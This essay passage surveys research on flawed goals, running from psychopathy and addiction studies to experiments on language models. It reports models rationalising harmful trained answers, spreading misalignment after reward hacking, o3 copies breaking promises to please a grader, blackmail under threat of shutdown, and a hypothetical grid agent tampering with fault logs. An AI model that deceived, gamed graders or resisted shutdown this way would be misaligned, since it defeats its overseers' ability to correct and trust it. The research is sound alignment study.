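Contrary to their expectations, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) found in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* that 13 patients with this damage did not avoid empathy when given the choice. Before seeing each photograph of a child refugee, participants chose whether to focus on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The patients chose feelings 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people with other brain damage and 37 per cent for healthy people. But choosing to focus on feelings required no sacrifice. In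 an earlier experiment that Scheffer and colleagues describe, participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a game for money. Healthy participants gave more to partners they thought were suffering, but patients with ventromedial damage did not.

### Knowing right from wrong

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, a lack of remorse, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. The usual explanation of psychopaths' crimes was that their emotional deficits prevent them from understanding morality. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser tested whether psychopaths instead understand morality well enough but aren't moved by it.

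Cima and colleagues gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Some involved harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Others involved direct physical harm, such as pushing a man in front of the trolley to stop it. All three groups were more willing to accept harm at a distance, with no significant difference between them.

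With only 14 psychopaths, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas about directly harming someone to benefit others, the psychopaths were 20 to 40 per cent more likely to accept the harm. Cima and colleagues had IQ scores for only 20 of the 37 offenders, and the psychopaths among them averaged 82, so these men weren't notably good reasoners. The dilemmas also didn't measure whether participants cared about the answers. Cima and colleagues based the "don't care" claim on the psychopaths' crimes and flat emotional responses. In a stress test, for example, their levels of a stress hormone didn't rise significantly.

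A study with better-matched groups found a small difference in judgement. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents*, compared 20 psychopathic prisoners with 25 other prisoners. Both groups had an average IQ of about 102. The prisoners rated actions from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (acceptable). In one story, Grace puts white powder from a container labelled "sugar" in her friend's coffee, but the powder is poison and the friend dies. The psychopaths rated such accidents 4.6 on average, while the other prisoners rated them 3.8. Both groups rated deliberate harm about 1.4 on average. Young and colleagues suggest that the victim's suffering affected the psychopaths less, so they judged Grace mainly by her innocent intention.

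That is a real difference in moral judgement, but it can't explain why someone would commit deliberate violence. The psychopaths condemned deliberate harm as strongly as the other prisoners did. (The other prisoners had committed crimes too, so correct moral judgement hadn't kept them out of prison either.)

The wording of a question can also matter. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered both "Is it acceptable to...?" and "Would you...?" about the same dilemmas. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would harm one person for a greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Cima and colleagues had asked the "would you" question and found no difference, so the two results partly conflict. Neither study observed actual behavior.

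Intelligence may even help someone give correct moral answers without moral concern. *Psychopaths and blame* discusses an experiment in which offenders had to separate acts that were wrong only because a rule forbade them from acts that would be wrong anyway. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict worse performance, though emotional deficits did. A clever person can work out how other people use moral words and copy that usage, and a language model has far more examples to copy.

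### Whether bad conduct comes with bad learning

Railton's suggestion that intelligence and moral responsiveness develop together draws on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, and such deficits do exist. *The role of serotonin 1B in the representation of outcomes* describes tasks in which people learn that one picture wins points and another loses them, then adapt when the two switch. People with strong psychopathic traits have difficulty with this kind of learning. Geurts, von Borries and colleagues (2022) found in *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* that unpleasant cues restrained behaviour less in violent offenders with stronger psychopathic tendencies.

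The deficit can be slight. In *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019) report two experiments, with 43 and 55 students. They found no difference in overall performance between students with stronger and weaker psychopathic traits. A model fitted to the students' choices suggested only that, in a task about avoiding losses, those with stronger traits learned less when outcomes were better than they expected.

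These findings give Railton some support, but they have another plausible explanation. Difficulty learning from punishment may cause both poor performance on these tasks and a failure to acquire moral habits. If so, an AI system without that difficulty could learn very well and still have bad goals. Studies that recruit in prisons may also exaggerate the deficits, because they miss psychopaths who plan well enough to avoid prison.

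The better evidence for Railton comes from two people who suffered frontal damage before they were 16 months old. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, found that both behaved badly as adults, much like patients injured later in life. But unlike those patients, they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. Perhaps children need normal emotional responses to learn morality, while adults who have already learned it can lose those responses and keep the knowledge. Even so, the two had normal basic cognitive abilities, so their general intelligence had developed without much moral understanding. Language models learn about morality from text, which may not require anything like a child's emotional responses.

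### Wanting without liking

Addiction is a closer parallel to a flawed goal, because the person often pursues something specific with persistence and skill. In *The Neural Basis of Drug Craving* (1993), Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argued that addictive drugs change how much people want them (the pull to seek them out) without changing how much people like them (the pleasure of having them).

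Animal experiments show that wanting and liking can occur separately. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in certain parts of rats' brains, the rats would starve unless someone fed them. They still licked their lips at a sweet taste, so they seemed to like food without wanting it. Electrical stimulation of another brain area made rats eat eagerly but with no extra sign of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive, so a person may crave a drug intensely while expecting little pleasure from it.

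If they are right, Hume was too optimistic about how easily people give up a desire that rests on a false belief. Someone may stop believing that a drug will make him happy but still crave it as much as before.

People can also plan well to satisfy a craving. In *Taking Care of Business* (1969), Edward Preble and John Casey described heroin users in poor parts of New York as busy and resourceful. Every day they had to raise money, find a reliable dealer and avoid the police. Their skill at getting heroin didn't make them want it less. However, the paper described street life and didn't test reasoning. Laboratory studies find that people with addictions tend to give less weight than others to later rewards, so they may plan a day well but still plan poorly for the year.

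### Paying people to abstain

Some treatment programmes pay people to stay off drugs, which makes abstaining more attractive without directly changing the appetite for them. This tests an idea much like prudential compliance. Higgins, Budney and colleagues (1994), in *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, gave 40 people the same counselling and offered half of them vouchers for cocaine-free urine samples. The vouchers rose in value with each consecutive clean sample and fell back to their starting value after a positive one. In the voucher group, 75 per cent completed the 24 weeks of treatment, against 40 per cent of the others. The longest unbroken period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the other group.

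So incentives can partly restrain a strong appetite. Even with vouchers, the average period of abstinence lasted less than half the programme. That may greatly improve a patient's life, but the same record would be unsafe in an agent that could black out a city with a single lapse.

Larger trials have followed people after the payments stopped. Volpp, Troxel and colleagues (2009), in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation*, offered half of 878 employees at an American company up to $750 to quit smoking. When the payments ended, 14.7 per cent had quit, compared with 5.0 per cent of those who received only information. Six months later the gap had narrowed to 9.4 per cent against 3.6 per cent. Ginley, Pfund and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment*, combined 23 trials on illegal drug use. Up to a year after payments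 ended, people who had been paid still had about 22 per cent higher odds of a drug-free test.

Some of the benefit therefore lasts, more than a simple theory of incentives would predict. The trials mostly measured drug use, not craving, so they can't show whether the appetite had changed. Someone who stays off cocaine for three months may find a job, lose touch with friends who use it, and get used to living without it. A language model with fixed parameters has fewer ways to change like this. If its engineers stopped rewarding it for leaving the fault log alone, its old reasons for tampering could return at full strength.

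People who join a treatment programme have usually also decided that they want to stop. Like Aristotle's weak-willed guest, they already judge that they should act differently, and the payment helps them do so. A payment can't give the same help to an agent whose final goal is a low number, because that agent has no such judgement to act on.

The programmes also depend on a test that is hard to cheat. Clinics pay for a clean urine sample rather than a patient's claim to be clean, and staff may watch patients provide it so that they can't substitute someone else's. Skill at finding drugs is little help in beating such a test, whereas the grid agent's skill with software is what it would need to get past a program that checks its log.

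## Experiments on models trained towards flawed goals

Researchers who work with language models can train a chosen flaw into a model that didn't have it, whereas clinicians have to study whatever flaw an injury or an addiction has left behind. The researchers can also read what the model writes while it works out an answer, and run the same test on copies saved earlier in training. This lets them see whether a model's reasoning corrects a flawed objective, restrains it or serves it. However, the flaws are artificial, and some of the models are small.

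### Finding reasons for the trained answer

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. This is a small language model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In one setting, the model earned reward for complying with requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. The other four settings were harmless and involved giving advice on a choice. The researchers trained one copy of the model to recommend a safe option over a gamble, one to recommend the gamble, one to recommend a benefit now over a larger one later, and one to recommend waiting for the larger benefit.

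In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training question, setting out its reasoning before its answer. The algorithm then moved the model towards the response with the highest score and away from the one with the lowest. The researchers put no direct pressure on the content of the reasoning. The model initially refused to explain how to rob a bank at gunpoint, but after four rounds it gave step-by-step instructions.

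Over the course of training, the researchers also gave each model about 60 new questions, along with written principles that opposed what it was learning. The principles required the model trained to comply with harmful requests to consider the intent behind a request, the risks, and how its response would reduce them. They required the model trained to recommend the immediate benefit to favour the long term. In all five settings, the models followed the principles less and less as training went on.

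The models considered their principles, but wrote increasingly strained arguments that these supported what they were about to do. One model concluded that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, which would raise awareness of racism and so help to combat it. Another, whose principles required it to choose whatever had the greatest long-term benefit, chose the immediate benefit and added that it might not even need the larger one in a year. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means starting with the conclusion you want and then looking for support for it.

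The harmless settings are the most informative part of the experiment. A model trained to be cautious gave reasons for caution when its principles favoured risk, and a model trained to take risks did the reverse. Neither preference is bad in any ordinary sense, and Llama could evidently argue for both. The effect therefore needs only a conflict between what training rewarded and what the principles favour.

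In these tests, the models' reasoning supported the trained objective. The models were given the relevant considerations in plain words and told to work through them one at a time, but they still didn't return to the answer the principles required. Unlike the agent that hoarded keys in the maze, which could give no reasons for what it did, Llama could give many, and they made its conduct look better without improving it. Howe and Carroll also found that these justifications sometimes persuaded a small model checking the answers to approve violations it would otherwise have caught.

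It is less clear that the reasoning produced the answers. Training may have fixed the answer so firmly that the model would have given it whatever reasoning came before it. Howe and Carroll separate this issue, which researchers call faithfulness, from the one they studied. A model's written reasoning could accurately record a biased process, or it could be a careful argument that had nothing to do with the choice. Their experiment doesn't determine which happened.

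### How far to trust the result

Deciding whether an argument is motivated takes judgement, and the researchers had far too many arguments to read themselves. They gave the job to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model, which scored each piece of reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check it, one of the two authors scored 50 examples by hand. The scores matched exactly in 27 cases and came within one point in 46. In one case they were at opposite ends of the scale. When the researchers counted scores of 3 and above as motivated, Cohen's kappa was 0.80. (On this measure, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.)

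The agreement is good, but all 50 examples came from one harmless setting, late in the training of the model that preferred immediate benefits. So the check is weaker evidence about the scores for harmful requests, where the arguments were probably quite different.

The wording of the test may also have contributed to the result. In the four harmless settings, the model had to say what it thought the correct answer was before going through the principles, which probably encouraged it to defend that answer. The researchers therefore tried a stricter version, telling the model just to follow the principles. Compliance was higher on average, but in most settings it still fell as training continued, if less smoothly.

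Other doubts are harder to remove. The researchers tested one small model and ran each experiment once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary. Training Llama for ten passes over fewer than 240 questions may also have damaged its general ability to follow instructions, which would lower compliance even if the model had learned nothing like a goal. Every training example pushed against the later principles, which no company would do on purpose. Howe and Carroll ask what would happen if only 5 per cent of the examples did so. The model might misbehave 5 per cent of the time, learn to ignore the occasional bad example, or work out which users would reward the bad behaviour and misbehave only with them.

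### When cheating spreads

Llama learned the narrow preferences that the researchers rewarded. Training on a flawed score can also change a model's behavior more broadly. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack also became more likely to misbehave in situations unlike their training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody directly rewarded the other misconduct.

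*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that misalignment rose when models began to hack, but not in training runs where the model never learned to hack. This suggests that something about learning to cheat carried over to the models' other behavior, and that reinforcement learning in general was not responsible.

Inoculation prompting, which means adding a prompt during training that describes the hack as acceptable, reduced the spread. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained with prompts that presented hacking as consistent with good behaviour had misalignment scores very close to those of models that never learned to hack.

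The effect of training on a model may depend on how the model interprets its conduct, as well as on the reward. If a model is rewarded for cheating when it has every reason to think cheating is forbidden, training would strengthen its willingness to do forbidden things. If it has permission, the same cheating would just be a way of following instructions. A locksmith is in a loosely similar position when he opens a door at the owner's request. He makes the same movements as a burglar and may be paid as well, but he doesn't come to think of himself as a criminal, because he has the owner's permission.

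A second experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* complicates this explanation. The researchers trained a model on invented documents which taught that reward hacking is compatible with aligned behaviour, rather than giving it permission in a prompt. The model seemed to learn this. It expressed the belief much more often than the original model did, including when someone argued against it, and viewed its own hacks more favourably. However, the belief didn't protect it from emergent misalignment.

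So a model can state a view of its conduct, defend it in debate, and still learn from that conduct as if it held no such view. The belief may have been too shallow, as the paper's title suggests. Or the prompt may have worked by tying the cheating, and everything that came with it, to the presence of the prompt, rather than by changing what the model thought about cheating. The misconduct would then seem to disappear in ordinary tests but could return when a conversation resembled the training prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context.

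Inoculation reduces the spread of misconduct from a hack, but the model still learns the hack. If engineers inoculated the grid agent, they would tell it during training that it may tamper with the fault log. That might keep it from becoming dishonest in general, but it would still know how to tamper with the log, and the engineers would have to rely on it to notice that the permission no longer applied.

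### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

One explanation for the spread is that a model rewarded for cheating learns to pursue the approval of its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) as a goal separate from doing the task. This is difficult to test because the two goals usually lead to the same behaviour. For example, if the grader rewards helpful code, a model pursuing the grader's approval will write helpful code.

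In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found a way to separate them. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The definition applies whether the model wants approval as a final goal or as an instrumental one, perhaps to avoid retraining.

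Telling a model that its grader and its users want different things, then seeing which it obeys, is an unreliable test because capable models often recognise it. In one transcript, a model chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that choice, so the choice was further evidence that it was trying to please graders rather than users.

The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs before testing them. They generated thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and meeting transcripts, about what different parties prefer. These documents never showed an AI system acting on the preferences, since a model might just copy that behaviour. Most of the preferences concerned trivial points of coding style. In one set, the grader favoured double quotation marks and users favoured single ones, while a second set reversed these preferences. The researchers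 trained one copy of a model on each set, gave both copies the same programming tasks, and compared their code.

An early version of the method failed because it changed beliefs about only one party. A model built to please OpenAI's leadership learned from its documents that EU law favoured a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it adopted the style. Setting two parties against each other prevents this kind of inference.

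The simplest measure of the result is

*R*(grader wants *f*, other party doesn't) − *R*(other party wants *f*, grader doesn't),

where *R* is how often a copy's work has feature *f*. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. For their main results, the researchers first converted each rate *R* into the logarithm of its odds, *R*/(1 − *R*). This gives proper weight to changes near 0 or 100 per cent, where a rate has little room to move.

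To check the method, they trained one model to be loyal to the grader, one to users and one to OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. The researchers think its training hadn't fully overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. That is plausible, but it means the method could miss a weak loyalty to users.

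### A promise not to edit a file

Højmark and colleagues then tested four copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a run of reinforcement learning that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later copies sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. Their choices between the other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tests and doubtful on others, including one that used realistic programming exercises.

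Quotation marks hurt nobody, so they repeated the method with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by using it. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reversed the two. The table gives the share of trials in which each copy broke its promise:

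| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds that the early copy would break a promise, and multiplied the odds for the late copy by nearly 70. This belief also had a larger effect on the late copy in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying figures in a report to regulators.

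In the right-hand column, where the grader rewarded honesty, the late copy was more honest than the early one, so anyone who had tested the two only under that condition would have preferred it. Respect for its developers doesn't explain this honesty, because the documents in that condition described the leadership as wanting the task finished. The model's goal was a high score, and its prudent reasoning restrained it only as long as it expected honesty to be rewarded.

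In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the late copy recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, even if the task gets done. It considered admitting that it couldn't finish, then considered whether the grader would pass that answer. It concluded that the automated tests would fail, so it made the promise and used the tool, a plan it called "explicit deception".

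This reasoning about means is sound. The Llama models had twisted their principles until they seemed to permit the trained answer, but the late copy understood the rule correctly, knew it was breaking it, and carried on. That seems to be stronger evidence against the idea that better reasoning would fix a flawed objective. A model that misreads its principles might behave better if it read them more carefully, but the late copy had already done so.

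The difference between the columns is more reliable than either percentage alone, because on the early copy both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest regardless of what the grader rewarded. These copies also had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

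### Reward hackers and a failed replication

The same method gives some support to the idea that learning to cheat teaches a model to please its grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks, scoring them only on whether they passed tests, and both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on one feature of coding style. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

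The documents about coding style never mentioned editing tests. If the models had learned only to edit tests, they would have little reason to care more about which kind of loop the grader preferred. The broader explanation, that they had learned to find out what the grader wants and supply it, fits better. Redwood's researchers, judging independently, also thought the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi. But Kimi was an exception on the promise-keeping task, where the cheating version didn't generally favor the grader's preferences more.

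The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is weaker, since it comes from a single run of one family of models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after this kind of training, but didn't find it.

Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the training didn't instill the intended beliefs. The warning is fair, but it also makes their claim harder to refute, because a critic who gets a null result may have used the wrong recipe. For now, the evidence supports the view that reinforcement learning can make a model more attached to its grader, but doesn't show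 that it usually does.

Most of the tests were also short programming tasks, far simpler than running a power grid. The method compares only the parties the researchers thought to include, so it could miss something a model gives more weight to, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. It may also fail on more capable models, which could detect an implanted belief and hide how they would act on it.

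### Why training might favour the grader

If only some training runs produce reward-seeking, developers need to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for this called trait selection decomposition. It describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can measure them. Teun van der Weij wrote the paper with colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they tested the framework on a range of models and training set-ups.

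A simplified calculation shows how selection of this kind can work. Suppose that in 10 per cent of its attempts at a task, a model reasons about what the grader will check. Those attempts score 0.8 on average, and the others score 0.6. If each round of training changes how common each kind of attempt is in proportion to its average score, the first kind rises to about 13 per cent after one round and 66 per cent after ten. This can happen without anyone intending it or noticing the habit. If the two kinds scored equally, the share would stay at 10 per cent.

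Varied training tasks could also favour habits that carry over between tasks, rather than tricks that work on only one. Working out what the grader will reward may be such a habit. Suppose developers can run 10,000 practice attempts. With ten tasks, a model gets 1,000 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn every task properly. With a thousand tasks, it gets only ten attempts at each, so a trick that works on one task gets very little practice, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can still get practice in all 10,000.

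That would limit a common remedy for goal misgeneralisation, which is to train on a wider range of situations. Thorstad expects this wider range to help narrow the problem as systems improve. It probably would help with an agent that hoards keys, because some of the new mazes would punish hoarding. But a reward-seeker would cope with the new mazes by working out what each one rewards.

Reward-seeking is useful on almost any task, but so are working out what the user really wants and skill at logic or arithmetic. A variety of tasks alone therefore doesn't favour following the grader over serving the user. Cases where the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want could favour it, because a model that follows the grader scores higher on them by definition. Fewer such cases would mean less pressure towards reward-seeking, which is a good reason to build better graders. But as Højmark and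 colleagues point out, a model that already predicts its grader well will also score highly with a better one, so improving the grader late in training may leave the reward-seeking in place.

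## Experiments on whether more reasoning or written principles make models safer

When training rewards the wrong thing, a model can use its reasoning to pursue that reward. Developers still hope that models will behave better if they think for longer, become more capable, or learn to reason from written principles. In experiments, longer reasoning has not reliably improved behavior. Written principles have helped more, particularly when training also explained the reasons for them, but the effect depends heavily on their content.

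### Steady and erratic mistakes

An agent with a flawed goal should tend to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error fits that description. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts.

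Suppose two coding agents each write a program that should pass ten tests, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. One agent is steady and passes the same six tests on every attempt. The other is erratic and has a 60 per cent chance of passing each test. Both fail 40 per cent of the tests on average.

The steady agent's results never change, so its variance is 0. Its bias² is 1 on the four tests it always fails and 0 on the other six, for an average of 0.40. The erratic agent averages 0.6 on every test, 0.4 short of a perfect score, so its bias² is 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

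| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Erratic agent | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 60% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column error-incoherence. They measured it in much this way on coding tasks. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on probabilities.

### What longer reasoning and larger models change

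The study covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software projects, and answered questions on topics such as being disconnected. Their errors were less consistent on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When Sonnet 4 was asked one question about disconnection repeatedly, it gave a different answer nearly every time.

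Harder tasks take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers compared longer-than-usual attempts with shorter ones at the same task. The longer attempts were still much less consistent, although about as accurate. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may keep reasoning because an attempt has already gone wrong. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and inconsistency fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

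Larger Qwen3 models made fewer mistakes overall. On easy questions their remaining mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models, but on the hardest questions they were as erratic or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Making these models larger reduced bias (consistent error) faster than variance (erratic error), so they seemed to learn the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

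Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes much more reliable. If bias² falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, variance's share of the error rises from 50 to 80 per cent, but the total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. These two kinds of failure call for different precautions. An erratic grid agent might open the wrong breaker and cut off a hospital. If the engineers ran it several times before acting, its answers would probably differ, which would alert them to the problem. In a test with o4-mini, averaging the answers from several attempts cut variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left bias unchanged. A grid agent with a steady wrong goal would recommend the same harmful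 step in every run, and if the engineers blocked that step, the agent would look for another way to reach its goal.

But bias is only a rough sign of a wrong goal. A model that makes the same arithmetic mistake every time has a large bias but may not be pursuing any goal. A grid agent whose goal is to keep the number of logged faults low might raise the reporting threshold one night, disable a sensor the next, and do nothing on the third because an engineer is watching. Its actions would look erratic even though its goal never changed.

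The study also provides the least evidence about flawed training objectives, the case that matters most here. The researchers point out that its tasks had right answers and sound scores. They divide bias into two parts, which correspond to failures of inner and outer alignment. If the training objective is badly specified, they expect the outer part to dominate as models become more capable, because the model's own errors shrink while the designers' error remains. The grid agent has such an objective, since its score counts only *recorded* outages.

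The commercial models in the study date from 2025. Agents have since become able to complete much longer tasks, which would be hard to do if their errors still built up at the old rate. Stronger agents may therefore be consistent enough to pursue a bad goal. As agents become more dependable, a larger share of the harm they still cause would come from flaws in their goals.

### Training models to reason from safety rules

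Companies used to teach safe behaviour mainly through examples of good and bad answers, from which a model had to work out the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) described a more direct method, which the company used for o1 and related models. OpenAI started with a reasoning model that had been trained to be helpful but had no safety training. It put the relevant safety rules in the model's prompts and collected responses in which the model reasoned about them. It then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on those responses, so that the model learned to recall the rules unaided. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with a grader that was given the rules, to improve the model's reasoning.

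In one example, a user asked in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police couldn't trace, and told the model not to reveal the decoded text. The model decoded the request, recognised the trick, considered the policy on helping people break the law, and refused. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted such jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also refused fewer harmless requests. These results are good evidence that reasoning can make rules more effective, at least when the bad goal is the user's.

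Later work found that unsafe habits can survive this kind of training. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small open models on examples of careful safety reasoning written by larger reasoning models. The small models learned to reason in the same style but still gave some harmful answers. On requests they had first answered harmfully, they often gave safe answers in more than half of eight attempts.

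When the model gave a harmful answer, its internal activity tended to look more like that of the original model before safety training. The researchers therefore had the model generate eight answers and chose the one for which its internal activity least resembled the original model's. This cut the success rate of attacks by 28 to 35 per cent on average across three sets of harmful prompts. It also reduced scores on mathematics and general knowledge by about 8 and 11 per cent. Further reinforcement learning for safety didn't remove the problem, and choosing among answers in this way still helped afterwards.

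These failures were partly erratic, which helps a developer who can choose among several answers, but also an attacker who can ask repeatedly. If a harmful request works one time in five, someone who tries it ten times has about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A model may need to follow rules it wasn't trained on, because a hospital and a bank want different things from it. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five open models to draft an answer, criticise it against whatever principles they were given, and revise it if necessary. The principles changed from one training example to the next, so memorising them was little use. On principles they had never seen, the trained models won between 82.5 and 94.7 per cent of comparisons against versions that were only given the principles in a prompt. They also beat models that were told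 to criticise and revise their answers but not trained to do so, and they committed fewer serious violations.

This result looks very different from Howe and Carroll's, whose models twisted their principles to justify the answers that training had rewarded. Bell and colleagues rewarded revisions that followed the principles better. The two experiments fit together if reasoning about principles mostly helps when training rewards following them. (Another language model judged which answers were better, so some of the gain could reflect that judge's tastes, although the researchers checked its judgements against people's.)

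An answer can also sound principled without being so. *TenetBench* (2026) tests models against fifteen codes of professional ethics for auditors, nurses, notaries and others. To catch such answers, it counts a breach whenever a model warns that a request conflicts with the code and then does what the code forbids, a pattern the researchers call "safety theatre".

### Whether models recognise a test

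All these gains appeared in tests, and a model might behave well partly because it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of such recognition by searching the internal activity of six open models for a pattern that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations. Given one prompt of each kind, the pattern they found in each model would, at its best, pick out the test more than 70 per cent of the time.

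In an honesty test, a judge found no sign in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses that the model thought it was being tested. The internal pattern barely predicted which responses would mention testing. But models mentioned testing more often when the researchers artificially strengthened the test-like side of the pattern, so the pattern has some influence on what they write.

If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is therefore only weak evidence that it thinks the test is real use. But the study measured what models said about being tested, and didn't establish that recognising a test made them safer. Some of the improvement from safety training could come from models learning how to behave when someone seems to be checking, and these results don't show how much. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that has already declined to give a verdict on one leading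 model because the model remarked so often that it was being tested.

### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

Developers can guard against this by testing models in situations unlike those used in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind at Anthropic. They put a model in charge of tasks at a fictional organisation and gave it a chance to pursue its assigned goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option an average of 22 per cent of the time across three such tests.

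They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new examples in which the AI was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. Training on the best set of these reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and using roughly three times as much material reduced it to about 1 per cent.

Another set of examples worked as well with about one twenty-eighth of the material, and looked much less like the tests. In each example, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The most important step in preparing them was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. A model trained on answers that skipped this step still took the harmful option 19 per cent of the time.

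In one test, a model with the goal of serving American interests learned that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down. In a typical explanation from before the training, the model reasoned that shutdown would prevent it from pursuing its goal, so it should use the affair as leverage. After training on the advice examples, a model with the same goal considered blackmail and rejected it, adding, "The integrity with which I pursue goals matters." The assigned goal was as narrow as before, but the model now had a value that limited the means it would use to pursue it.

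This is some of the best evidence that such values can restrain a real model, but it doesn't show that the explanations alone made the difference. To get the better examples, the researchers had told the AI to be honest and open, to admit uncertainty, and to leave final decisions to people. So the examples differed in the values they expressed as well as in how fully they explained them. The model may have learned to defer to people without learning why it should.

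Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The researchers suspect that a model without enough relevant safety training falls back on what it learned from older fiction about AI. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

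A model trained on examples resembling a test can also behave well on that test and still misbehave elsewhere, whether or not it knows it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on examples resembling the blackmail tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never trained on those examples.

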